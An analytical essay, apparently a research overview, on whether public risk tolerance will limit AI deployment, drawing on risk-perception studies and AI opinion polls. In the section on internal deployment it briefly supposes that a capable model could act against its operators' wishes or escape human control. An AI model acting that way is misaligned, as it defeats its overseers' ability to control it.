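# Will public risk tolerance limit the deployment of AI?

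## What it means for public tolerance to limit AI

Risk tolerance is the level of risk from an activity that people will put up with, given its benefits and who controls it. It varies widely between technologies and does not closely follow the number of deaths. Around 1990, traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain and hardly anyone stopped using the roads, while nuclear power worried many people, as the Health and Safety Executive, the country's safety regulator, noted in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). Refusal to tolerate a risk can lead to a ban. Italy shut its nuclear plants after a 1987 referendum, and most European Union countries grow no genetically modified crops, although European scientific bodies have judged approved varieties as safe as ordinary ones.

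Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe hope that an alarmed public will stop it in time, and some investors worry that public opposition will reduce their returns. Both groups assume that public tolerance can limit AI. That would take more than public dislike, since a technology can spread for decades while most people dislike it.

### Tolerating a risk and accepting it

The distinction between tolerating and accepting a risk comes from the British debate over nuclear power. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. Until then, HSE wrote, people had tended to regard the size of industrial risks as a matter for experts. In its response to Layfield, HSE distinguished the two terms, which are often used interchangeably.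 Accepting a risk means being prepared to take it more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk don't consider it negligible, but they live with it because it brings them certain benefits and they trust that someone is controlling it properly. They also expect whoever controls it to keep reducing it where possible.

Tolerance in this sense can therefore collapse while the physical danger stays the same, if the benefits start going to other people or the public stops trusting whoever is in charge. Trust is the weak point for AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults from February 2026, in which 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten were not confident that American companies would develop and use it responsibly. By HSE's definition, many of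 these people do not tolerate AI but endure it, perhaps because they see no way to refuse, and this is hard to distinguish from consent in a survey of attitudes.

A regulator applies the distinction by sorting risks into three groups. It rejects a risk that is too great or whose outcome is too bad, and it asks for no further precautions if the risk is already tiny. Any risk in between must be reduced until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means weighing the cost of each further precaution against what it achieves. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended this scheme beyond nuclear power and added that a society can tolerate a risk that some of its members would never agree to. So the public can tolerate AI even if a loud minority opposes it. A minority with a veto can also stop something that most people would have tolerated.

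HSE's view was that experts could not decide alone what level of risk is tolerable, because the people who bear a risk are entitled to judge it, through public discussion and their representative institutions. Khlaaf and Myers West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that nobody has done this for AI, and that companies and AI safety organizations have set the levels themselves. Their further claim, that talk of existential risk serves as a pretext for lower safety standards, is much more contentious, but the narrower point has some independent support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the documents in which AI developers say how they will manage severe risks. It gave one developer zero for the process by which it had set its tolerance, having found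 no evidence that the company had asked the public what risk it would accept. There is therefore no official figure for the tolerable risk from AI, and anyone who wants to know the public's tolerance has to infer it from what people say, buy and vote for.

### When a limit binds

Chips, electricity, money, customer demand, the law, and public tolerance all limit how much AI a society uses. If deployment can go no further than the tightest limit allows, it can increase only if that limit is loosened. Economists call that limit the binding constraint.

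Suppose a country's AI companies measure deployment in millions of hours of AI work a day. Chips would allow 60, electricity 40, money 70, demand 50, the law 90 and public tolerance 55. Deployment $D$ is then

$$D = \min(60, 40, 70, 50, 90, 55) = 40,$$

and electricity binds. Now a scandal cuts public tolerance from 55 to 45. The newspapers are furious and deployment stays at 40. Some years later new power plants raise the electricity limit from 40 to 80. Without the scandal deployment would have climbed to 50, where demand would have stopped it. It climbs only to 45, because public tolerance has become the binding constraint. The scandal did cost the companies something, but only once they had solved a different problem.

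So fierce hostility to AI does not prove that hostility limits AI, and rapid growth does not prove that the public will tolerate whatever comes next. Public tolerance is a limit if there would be more AI were people less opposed to it. This is harder to judge than the example suggests, because public opposition mostly works through the other five limits. Neighbors who block a data center (a building full of the computers that train and run AI models) leave companies short of computing power, customers who stay away reduce demand, and angry voters get laws passed. An analyst who sees only a shortage of computing power may miss the public opposition behind it. Few of the limits are hard ceilings, either. A company that meets resistance can often pay more, wait, or move, in which case the public has made AI slower or more expensive to deploy without capping it.

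In May 2026, Morgan Stanley analysts wrote that "public pushback is emerging as a binding constraint", chiefly on data centers, according to Axios in *An AI hate wave is here*. The article also cites a count by the data service Heatmap Pro, which found that a record number of data centers fell through in the first quarter of 2026 amid local resistance. That is evidence of a limit on particular buildings in particular places. It would limit AI as a whole only if companies could not replace the lost projects elsewhere.

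### Four activities the public might limit

"Deploying AI" covers at least four activities, and they expose a company to the public in very different ways.

| Activity | What it consists of | Who can see it | How the public could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building infrastructure | Data centers and the power supply for them | Neighbors, local officials, electricity customers | Zoning votes, permits, lawsuits |
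| Training models | The long computation that produces a new model | Mostly the company itself | National law, limits on computing power |
| Releasing products | Offering a model to customers | Users, journalists, regulators | Boycotts, lawsuits, bans on particular uses |
| Internal deployment | A company's use of a model inside its own operations, without releasing it | The company's staff | Laws that force disclosure or inspection |

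A limit on one part of AI development or deployment need not affect the others. A county that turns down a data center does not stop the developer from training its next model in another state. If a legislature bans AI from giving medical advice, the developer can still use the same model to write its own software. Ordinary people have the most power over what they can see, such as a nearby data center or an app on their phone. They have almost no power over training and internal deployment unless a government acts for them, because there is no site to picket and no product to boycott.

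The difference matters most for the worst outcomes. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, has its abilities once training ends, even if no one outside the company ever uses it. If those abilities include a catastrophic capability, meaning that the model could cause mass deaths or a loss of human control, or help someone do so, keeping it off the market prevents customers from misusing it. But someone could still steal it, and it could still act against its operators' wishes inside the company.

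Public pressure on one part of AI can slow others. Fewer data centers mean less computing power for everything else, and a company that cannot sell products will struggle to pay for training. But pressure can also shift activity from one part to another. A developer that expects an outcry over its strongest model has a reason to keep it for internal use, where it can help build the next one.

### Attitudes, use and political action

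People also use "public opinion" to mean three different things that can conflict. Stated attitudes are what people tell pollsters. Use is what they do with AI themselves. Political action is anything that puts pressure on someone with the power to block a deployment, such as votes, protests, lawsuits, or objections at a planning meeting.

Public attitudes toward AI are now much more negative than its widespread use would suggest. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users of the company's products in September 2026. In a US poll that month, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The comparison is loose because OpenAI's users live all over the world and the poll covered one country. Axios noted that opinion is more positive globally, with 59% of respondents in 2025 expecting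 more good than harm from AI.

The Pew survey allows a tighter comparison because it asked the same people both questions. It found that 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024 (under a slightly different question), and 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly. These sum to 112%, so at least 12% of adults must be in both groups, and the real overlap is probably much larger. The age pattern also suggests that use and concern overlap. Adults under 50 were about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT (57% against 28%), yet those under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. Estimates of use depend on the measure. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* relies on software data rather than survey answers, and puts use at 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the richer countries of the "Global North" over a single quarter, well below Pew's figure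 for Americans who ever use a chatbot.

People can consistently use a chatbot every day and want the whole industry to slow down, because by giving up the chatbot they would lose a useful tool without slowing AI. Users also choose the risk of a wrong answer, whereas other people impose the pace of AI development on them, and HSE observed long ago that people tolerate much less risk when it is imposed than when they choose it. Pew's respondents were likewise more pessimistic about society than about themselves, with 40% expecting AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting one on their own lives. Heavy use is therefore weak evidence that people consent to the technology as a whole. It is better evidence that a ban on the products would meet resistance, because many voters would feel the loss immediately.

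Salience, the weight people give an issue when they vote, protest or choose what to buy, links their attitudes to political action. AI's salience has been low. In a poll for the magazine The Argument, a quarter of voters thought that AI could drive humanity extinct but did not rank it as an important issue, and only 6% put AI among their top two issues. Gizmodo reported a poll in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, though it had risen more than any other over the past year.

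In the American midterm elections of November 2026, over half of voters said data centers were a major factor in their vote, and large majorities opposed one in their own community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The issue helped the Democrats, but Republicans still voted overwhelmingly for their own party's candidates, although most of them also opposed a local data center. When voters had to name the most important issue facing the country, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). Voters can call many issues major factors, but the one they rank first usually decides their vote. Still, a party may change its position on an issue without losing an election over it, and a planning board may give way to fifty angry residents regardless of national polls.

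### What would settle the matter

Whether public tolerance will limit AI depends on which harms lead the public to refuse it, whether that happens before AI develops catastrophic capabilities, and how long the refusal lasts.

The main hypothesis about which harms would lead the public to limit AI is that people react more to the kind of harm than to its size, so a few strange and uncontrollable deaths could stop a technology when thousands of ordinary deaths would not. Small but frightening accidents that halted a technology would support this, as would experiments in which people accept one risk but reject another that is equally deadly. Restrictions that track the number of victims would count against it, as would frightening AI incidents of this kind that led to no restrictions.

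Whether public refusal comes early enough depends on what the public limits as well as when. Laws that already hold back training or internal deployment would be strong evidence that it can come early enough. So would a record of governments stopping other technologies because of warnings or minor accidents, before any disaster. Evidence against this would be that governments act only after mass deaths, or that every limit falls on products and buildings while companies keep improving their most capable models internally.

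A public refusal is lasting if it continues after the fear that caused it has faded. That can happen because nobody bothers to repeal a law, or because the engineers and suppliers have moved on to other work. Bans still in force decades after attitudes have softened would be evidence for lasting limits. Evidence against them would include a moratorium (a temporary legal halt) that lapses unopposed, or a government that reverses itself as soon as energy prices rise or a rival country pulls ahead. Even a short halt could matter a good deal if it came just before a dangerous capability arrived and people used the time to prepare.

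## How people judge the risk of a technology

The idea that people react more to the kind of harm than to its size came out of a dispute over how safe a technology has to be. In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr proposed to settle the dispute with accident statistics. He argued that societies had already found acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technologies by trial, error and correction, so the death rates of long-established activities should show how much risk people will accept. This argument relies on revealed preference, meaning what people accept in practice, inferred from their behavior or the risks their society lives with.

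### Reading acceptance from accident records

For each of several activities, Starr estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure and the benefit in dollars per person per year. He plotted one against the other, with voluntary activities such as hunting and skiing on one curve and involuntary ones on another. The voluntary curve lay about three orders of magnitude higher, from which he concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk when they choose it. Risk also rose steeply with benefit. He put the relation at about the third power,

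$$R \propto B^3,$$

so that people would put up with an activity eight times as deadly if it brought them twice the benefit. Wages and accident rates in mining seemed to follow the same rule.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's data by computer and got different exponents. For voluntary activities, risk rose with about the 1.8 power of benefit, so doubling the benefit went with about 3.5 times the risk. The involuntary curve had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had no benefit figure, so its position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. The other three (motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power) gave roughly a sixth power, so doubling the benefit went with 64 times the risk. Curves with such different slopes can't stay 1,000-fold apart. If the gap were 1,000 at one level of benefit, it would be about 54 at twice that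 level, since $1000/2^{6-1.8} \approx 54$, and at still higher benefits the curves would cross.

Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 from the economic output of the utilities. When they subtracted the $2 an hour that miners earned for the work itself, apart from its danger, the cubic relation in mining became nearly linear. They agreed that choice and personal control matter to people, but doubted that the effect could be quantified this way. They noted that Starr had attached caveats to his results, but that other writers often left them out.

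A better fit would not have answered the more basic objection that people have not necessarily approved the risks they live with. A miner may take a dangerous job because the town has no other. People also decide based on how large a risk seems to them, but accident records show only how large it was. When people use a technology more as it gets safer, safety may not be the reason. Car travel in America grew about sevenfold while driving became less deadly, but Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable incomes grew about fourfold over the same period. Travel may have grown because more people could afford a car.

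### Asking people directly

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues in Oregon took the other route and asked. Surveys measure stated preference, meaning what people say they would accept. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) the team recruited 76 people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and the members' husbands. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, later repeated the study online with nearly the same instructions, and they describe the procedure in detail:

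1. Participants considered 30 activities and technologies, from skiing and food coloring to handguns and nuclear power. One group ranked them by benefit to society and ignored the risks, while the other group ranked them by the risk of dying and ignored the benefits. Each participant gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as much.
2. Everyone then judged whether each item was too risky, acceptable as it stood, or safer than it needed to be, and by what factor the risk could or should change. "Acceptable" meant that extra safety would not be worth its cost.
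3. Everyone rated each item on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, whether skill or care can avert it, how new it is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

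Dividing a hazard's perceived risk by the factor from the second step gives its acceptable risk. If people rate a hazard at 60 and want it four times safer, its acceptable risk is 60/4 = 15.

In half of the 1978 judgments, participants wanted the activity to be safer, and in only 40% did they think the risk was about right. So people were living with many risks they did not approve of, as Starr's critics had suspected. A weak form of Starr's second finding held up. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, although perceived risk had no clear relation to it. The correlation between acceptable risk and benefit (a measure of how closely two sets of numbers move together, from −1 to 1) was 0.42 among those who had scored risks and 0.31 among those who had scored benefits. With only 30 items, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.31 about one time in ten.

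### From nine scales to dread and unknown risk

Factor analysis summarizes many measurements with a few numbers, called factors. For example, a tailor who measures customers in nine places will find that long arms tend to go with long legs, and wide waists with wide hips. Two factors, length and girth, would reproduce most of each customer's nine measurements.

Fischhoff's team first averaged the participants' ratings, which left a table of 30 hazards by nine scales, and worked out how strongly each scale correlated with every other. The procedure then looks for the weighted sum of the scales that captures as much as possible of the differences among the hazards. That sum is the first factor. The second is another weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. If the ratings are put on a common scale, the rating $x_{ij}$ of hazard $i$ on scale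 $j$ is then roughly

$$x_{ij} \approx a_j F_i + b_j G_i,$$

where $F_i$ and $G_i$ are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the scale's "loadings", its correlations with each factor. Squaring a loading gives the share of a scale's variation that the factor accounts for.

Researchers choose the names for the factors. Fischhoff's team called theirs technological risk and severity, and later researchers settled on unknown risk and dread risk. Hazards high in unknown risk feel new, unobservable, delayed in effect and poorly understood by science. Hazards high in dread risk feel uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and able to kill many people at once. The table below shows the loadings Fox-Glassman and Weber give for 1978 and for their own data from 2013, with the signs for control and newness reversed so that a positive number always goes with the description on the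 left.

| Description of the hazard | Unknown, 1978 | Dread, 1978 | Unknown, 2013 | Dread, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed in effect | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
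| Kills many at once | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |
| Share of all variation | 59% | 21% | 47% | 37% |

In the 1978 study, dread and mass death loaded slightly more on the "unknown" factor than on the "dread" factor, and lack of control loaded almost entirely on the "unknown" factor. The usual account, which groups dread, mass death and lack of control in one factor, comes from later studies by the same group.

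### Regulation and warning signals

Slovic summarized that later work in *Perception of Risk* (*Science*, 1987). Dread mattered most to laypeople. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. Experts' ratings of risk instead closely followed the number of deaths a year. Members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 hazards, while experts ranked it 20th.

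The two factors also helped Slovic explain why some accidents have effects out of proportion to their casualties. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families and friends, because people understand trains, but a small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can have enormous consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. Slovic called the degree to which an accident serves as a warning to society its signal value, and people rated it highest for hazards that were both dreaded and unknown. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to tighter regulation of the industry and stronger opposition to it.

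A public reaction out of proportion to the death toll need not be a mistake, because an accident with a new technology can teach people more about its risks than an accident with a familiar one. If railways have had 10 wrecks in 100,000 journeys, an eleventh raises the estimated danger by about a tenth. If a new kind of machine runs ten times without trouble and fails on the eleventh run, the estimate goes from no known failures to one in eleven, and nobody can say whether the next failure will be larger. That doesn't justify every reaction, since an accident can frighten people without telling them anything new.

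### How well the findings have held up

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in August 2013 on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They kept 75 participants, of whom 33 rated risks and 42 rated benefits. The ranking of the 30 items had changed little since 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Two factors again accounted for most of the variation, 84% compared with 80% in 1978. The dread factor had expanded to include much of what people said about control and choice. Nuclear power, which had been extreme on both factors in 1978, ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk, but it still had the highest rating for dread itself, 5.28 out of 7.

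Other results did not replicate. Participants wanted more safety in 26% of their judgments in 2013, down from 50% in 1978. In 1978, people wanted the largest risk reductions for the hazards they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were about 0.2, too weak to distinguish from chance. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that many of the activities had become safer and that people had grown used to them. But some of the 2013 answers are strange. On average, participants wanted skiing to be about ten times safer and considered handguns and smoking acceptable as they were, although they gave skiing about half the risk score of smoking. The sample was small, so this could be noise, or it could be a data-handling error. The lost correlation is therefore weak evidence that people no longer connect risk with the need for safety.

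In the 2013 study, the dread and unknown factors together explained about 60% of the differences in perceived risk. Dread raised perceived risk but the unknown factor lowered it, which complicates the common claim that people fear whatever is strange and dreadful. Most of the items that scored highest were old and familiar causes of death, such as handguns, smoking, fire fighting and motor vehicles. People seem to have a rough idea of what kills when researchers ask them about the risk of dying. So unfamiliarity probably affects how people interpret an accident more than how dangerous they think the technology is from day to day.

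Both studies averaged the participants' answers, and averages can show a pattern that few individuals share. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, tested for this by asking 382 people to rate the risks and benefits of 24 activities, including nine new to the list that covered contemporary concerns such as global warming and fake news on the internet. Dread and unknown risk appeared again in the averages, but individual answers gave the two factors only modest support. Averaging cancels out differences between people, so the two factors describe hazards better than they describe how each person judges them. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg had made a similar criticism in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), where he estimated that the model explains only about 20% of the variation in raw individual answers.

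The pandemic let researchers study how people differ in judging a single hazard. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) covers American views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each, measured on nine scales. For all four topics, mass death, dread and fatality formed one factor, and the scales for ignorance among the public and among scientists formed another. Lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor for two of the topics. These two scales also switched factors between 1978 and 2013, so researchers cannot treat them as a fixed part of either of the first two. This is a problem when applying the method to a new technology, because choice and control are what a government or company can most easily change.

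There is less replication evidence for the 1978 study than its fame would suggest. Chambers (2022), in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, approved a plan for a preregistered replication, in which researchers fix the main analyses before collecting data. Toby Wise, a psychologist who reviewed the plan, wrote that nobody had yet attempted a replication that was preregistered or large enough to detect the effects reliably. He also noted that recruiting more people would not add data points to an analysis of averages, which has only one per hazard. With the plan's 14 hazards, such an analysis could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.68 or more. Studies with 30 hazards can detect only somewhat weaker correlations.

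### Benefits, worldviews and trust

None of the nine scales covers what people gain from a hazard, what they believe about society, or who is in charge. Factor analysis can only summarize answers to the questions in the survey, so the two factors can't rule out explanations the survey left out. Three such explanations have supporters, and each makes predictions that dread does not.

People judge the risk of a technology partly by how much they like it. They tend to think that riskier technologies are less beneficial, which puzzled researchers for a long time, as *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) recounts. Among real technologies, risk and benefit should if anything rise together, since people don't tolerate something that is both dangerous and useless. In 2000, the psychologist Melissa Finucane and her colleagues gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits of a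 technology, then measured their opinions of both. People who learned that the benefits were larger judged the risks to be smaller, although they had heard nothing new about the risks. Finucane's team inferred that a general feeling of liking or dislike drives both judgments, and called this the affect heuristic. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger experiments, covering three technologies, that again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit.

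Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey also found a very strong inverse relation between perceived risk and benefit within individuals. The 1978 study could hardly have detected this, because different people scored the risks and the benefits. If people judge risk by how much they like a technology, its perceived danger should fall when they start to gain from it and rise when the gains go elsewhere, even if the hazard hasn't changed. Dread alone predicts no change in either case. The nine scales may also fail to explain why people accept surgery. In 2013, people rated surgery high for dread (4.58, second only to nuclear power) and low for control, but its benefit score was also the second highest of the 30. A defender of the dread explanation could reply that surgery kills one patient at a time, so this example doesn't decide between the two explanations.

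A second group of researchers tries to explain why people disagree about risk. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people pick out the dangers that fit their view of how society should work. The legal scholar Dan Kahan developed this into a theory he calls cultural cognition. People who value free enterprise and established authority tend to play down industrial risks, because admitting them would justify restrictions on business, while people who value equality and collective responsibility tend to do the opposite. The theory predicts that two groups can disagree more about a hazard as they learn more about it. Consistent with this, Kahan and his colleagues reported in 2009 that views of nanotechnology differed little by worldview among people given no information, but split by worldview among those who had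 read balanced information.

Dread risk does not capture a split like this, because it gives each hazard a single position that everyone roughly shares. But Sjöberg estimated that worldviews by themselves explain only 5 to 10% of the variation in perceived risk. They may matter more in combination with the particular hazard. *An integrative framework for mapping the psychological landscape of risk perception* reports two studies of consumer products, with 4,228 people in total, in which worldview helped predict risk tolerance, but typically through its interaction with the type of product or the information about harm. The studies also found three dimensions behind people's judgments (benefits, dread and individual responsibility) but did not reproduce the earlier "unknown" dimension.

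The last possible explanation is trust, which HSE had already included in its definition of tolerating a risk. Few people can check the safety of a reactor or a vaccine, so they judge the people responsible instead. Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found in 2000 that trust in those managing a hazard was closely related to its perceived risk when people knew little about the hazard, and hardly at all when they knew a lot. If that is right, people's tolerance of the same machine should depend on who operates it, and a cover-up should reduce tolerance more than the accident it concealed. This would be a serious problem for AI, because few people understand how it works and most Americans doubt both the companies and the government.

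It is uncertain whether trust shapes people's attitudes to a technology or results from them. In 2005, Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon concluded that British people's trust in regulators of genetically modified food was mostly a consequence of their attitudes to the food, so those who disliked it distrusted whoever approved it. If so, a company that works on its reputation would not be addressing the cause of public opposition.

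Vaccination shows how hard it is to separate these explanations. Between 1978 and 2013, ratings of vaccines rose on both dread and unknown risk, even though vaccines became safer and scientists came to agree on them overwhelmingly. Participants also thought that scientists understood the risk of vaccines much better than the people exposed to it did, a gap well above the average for the 30 items. Falling trust could produce this pattern, as could a dispute that had become a matter of political identity, and the ratings don't show the cause.

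### From ratings to refusal

The method ranks technologies well. A psychologist who knows that a new technology seems uncontrollable, imposed and capable of killing many people at once can predict with some confidence that the public will dread it. Surveys about AI can test whether it is one of these technologies. The rankings are also stable enough for such a forecast to hold for decades. Signal value gives a reason to expect the largest reactions after accidents with technologies that are both dreaded and new, even if the accidents are small.

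People do not always reject a technology they see as risky. Commercial aviation had the second-highest score on the dread factor in 2013, and people kept flying. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items in a country where they remain legal. Nuclear power is the best example of perceived risk leading to rejection, but countries that gave it up could get their electricity in other ways, whereas travelers have no other quick way across an ocean. Participants in Fischhoff's study and its successors did not have to say what they would give up to be rid of a risk, or whether they would vote or march against it.

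Averages also hide the distribution of opinion, which matters when a minority can block something. Suppose two technologies both have an average dread rating of 4 out of 7. Everybody rates the first 4, while a fifth of the public rates the second 7 and the rest average 3.25. Only the second has strong opponents ready to fill a planning meeting. The participants in 1978 came from a group that the researchers described as generally liberal and environmentally minded, roughly the sort of people who organized against nuclear plants. Their ratings may have been a better guide to the protests of the time than a representative sample's.

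## Which AI harms people find intolerable

AI has several of the qualities that made people dread nuclear power. It is new, few people understand it, and most had no say in its arrival. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), which sorts American adults into groups by their views of AI, calls the technology "prototypically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability". That description comes from Slovic's theory, not from people's ratings of AI. In most of the recent research on AI, people are asked about risk, benefit, fear or acceptance, but not given the scales for dread, mass death and control.

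### AI and nuclear power on the same scales

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) used the nine classic scales of risk perception. Its Basel Risk Norms cover 1,004 sources of risk, including AI and nuclear energy. One sample of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the items were, and another of 2,360 people rated them on all nine scales. Participants had finished their ratings by October 10, 2022, seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, so the AI ratings reflect reactions to the idea of AI more than to a product.

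Hussain and colleagues analyze a thousand hazards together and do not single out AI or nuclear energy, but their results bear on comparisons between the two. Slovic's map, based on thirty hazards, puts nuclear power where high dread meets high unknown risk, and writers on AI tend to put AI there too. Only the dread axis of that map is clear across the thousand hazards. One component, made up largely of dread and fatality, correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk. The second component explained barely more than the third, fourth or fifth, and it did not match the old "unknown" factor, because some of the scales for newness and ignorance were at least as closely tied to the first component.

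AI's position on the dread axis depends on which kind of AI people have in mind. According to *An Integrated Approach to Nuclear Risk Governance in Decommissioning*, both dread and unknown risk contribute to strong public reactions to radiation, nuclear waste and accidents. AI clearly shares one dread quality, lack of control, but only some of its uses could cause death or catastrophe. Dong, Conway and colleagues identify another difference in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. People fear the failure or misuse of nuclear power, but AI can also take over roles that people think belong to humans. So the comparison with nuclear power probably holds for AI weapons and loss of control over AI, but is of little use for understanding reactions to AI that screens job applicants.

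### How the public weighs risk against benefit

*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,100 people in Germany and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 of 71 short predictions, such as "AI creates many jobs" or "AI considers humans as a threat". They judged how likely each prediction was to come true within ten years, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how good or bad it would be if it came true. The results are on a scale from −100 to 100.

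Brauner and colleagues then fitted an equation to each group, predicting a person's overall verdict $V$ on AI from the risk $R$ and benefit $B$ that the person saw in it. With all three on a scale from −1 to 1, the equations are

$$V_{\text{public}} = -0.04 - 0.36R + 0.70B, \qquad V_{\text{experts}} = -0.10 - 0.20R + 0.62B.$$

Among the public, 10 extra points of perceived risk go with a verdict 3.6 points lower, and about 5 extra points of benefit offset that. Among experts, about 3 are enough. The equations compare people with one another, so they don't show what would happen if a given product became more dangerous. But dread concerns only the risk, which counted for much less than benefit in both groups.

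The table gives the ratings for nine of the predictions, rounded, with the public's figure before the experts'.

| Prediction: AI ... | Likely | Risky | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 68 / 91 | 68 / 78 | −66 / −92 |
| supervises our private life | 56 / 61 | 67 / 65 | −51 / −67 |
| determines warfare | 24 / 40 | 66 / 72 | −51 / −45 |
| administers justice | −29 / −6 | 65 / 40 | −43 / −12 |
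| decides on hiring, promotions and terminations | 25 / 55 | 58 / 56 | −46 / −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | 18 / −24 | 57 / 44 | −46 / −51 |
| destroys many jobs | 46 / 57 | 49 / 46 | −34 / 3 |
| destroys humanity | −20 / −76 | 42 / 31 | −43 / −81 |
| leads to personal loneliness | 26 / −22 | 40 / 18 | −44 / −48 |

The public gave the end of humanity a lower risk score than an AI that decides who gets hired. People may have doubted that it would happen, but that can't explain their overall ratings, for which they were asked to suppose that the prediction had come true. In those ratings, they put the destruction of humanity level with loneliness. Most participants took less than ten minutes to complete the survey, which included about 75 of these ratings, and many may have reacted to the tone of a statement without working out what it meant. Experts rated the destruction of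 humanity worse than loneliness, at −81 and −48, but only about 25 experts rated each prediction, so any one of their averages could be off by 20 points or more.

So these scores are weak evidence of how people view extinction. They are better evidence of how people view ordinary uses, which they can picture. The public disliked being watched, judged and sorted by a machine about as much as it disliked AI in war.

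### Jobs that people want humans to do

Dong and colleagues asked 500 people in each of 20 countries how afraid they were, from 0 to 100, of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. AI judges were the most or second most feared in all 20 countries. AI journalists were the least or second least feared in 17. Average fear was above 64 in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, and below 53 in Turkey, Japan and China.

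To explain the differences, the team asked participants how warm, sincere, tolerant, fair, competent, determined, intelligent and imaginative a good holder of each job should be, and how much of each trait AI could have at its full potential. A trait counted as a match if AI reached the required level. For example, someone who wanted a judge to score 90 for fairness and thought AI could reach only 70 would record no match for fairness. Each extra match was associated with about one point less fear, so a machine that matched on all eight traits would be only about eight points less frightening than one that matched on none. The number of matches explained 0.4% of the differences in fear among individuals, but 40% of the differences in averages by country and occupation. The model also consistently predicted less fear of AI judges than people reported, so something besides missing human traits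 makes them frightening.

Michel and Siegrist (2026), in *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, asked 923 people in German-speaking Switzerland to divide 17 tasks between humans and AI on a slider from 0 (all human) to 100 (all AI). Court judgments again had the lowest average, at 22, compared with 26 for hiring, 28 for driving and 67 for searching for information. Nearly a quarter of the participants wanted no AI in court at all.

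Perceived risk explains part of this ranking. People wanted less AI where an error would be riskier and more where the task seemed objective, and together the two ratings accounted for half of the differences between tasks. But people gave AI a larger share of medical diagnosis (33) than of hiring, even though they rated errors in diagnosis the riskiest of all, at 72, and errors in hiring only 53.

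Trust in AI predicted how much of the work a person would hand over to it. The trust items were mostly about ability, such as whether AI makes fair decisions or can assess the consequences of its actions. Two other items asked whether AI can intentionally do bad things or give wrong advice, and agreement with them did not significantly predict how much AI people wanted in ordinary tasks. The data are correlations from a single survey, which included no task where a deceptive machine could do large-scale damage.

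### Rules rather than bans

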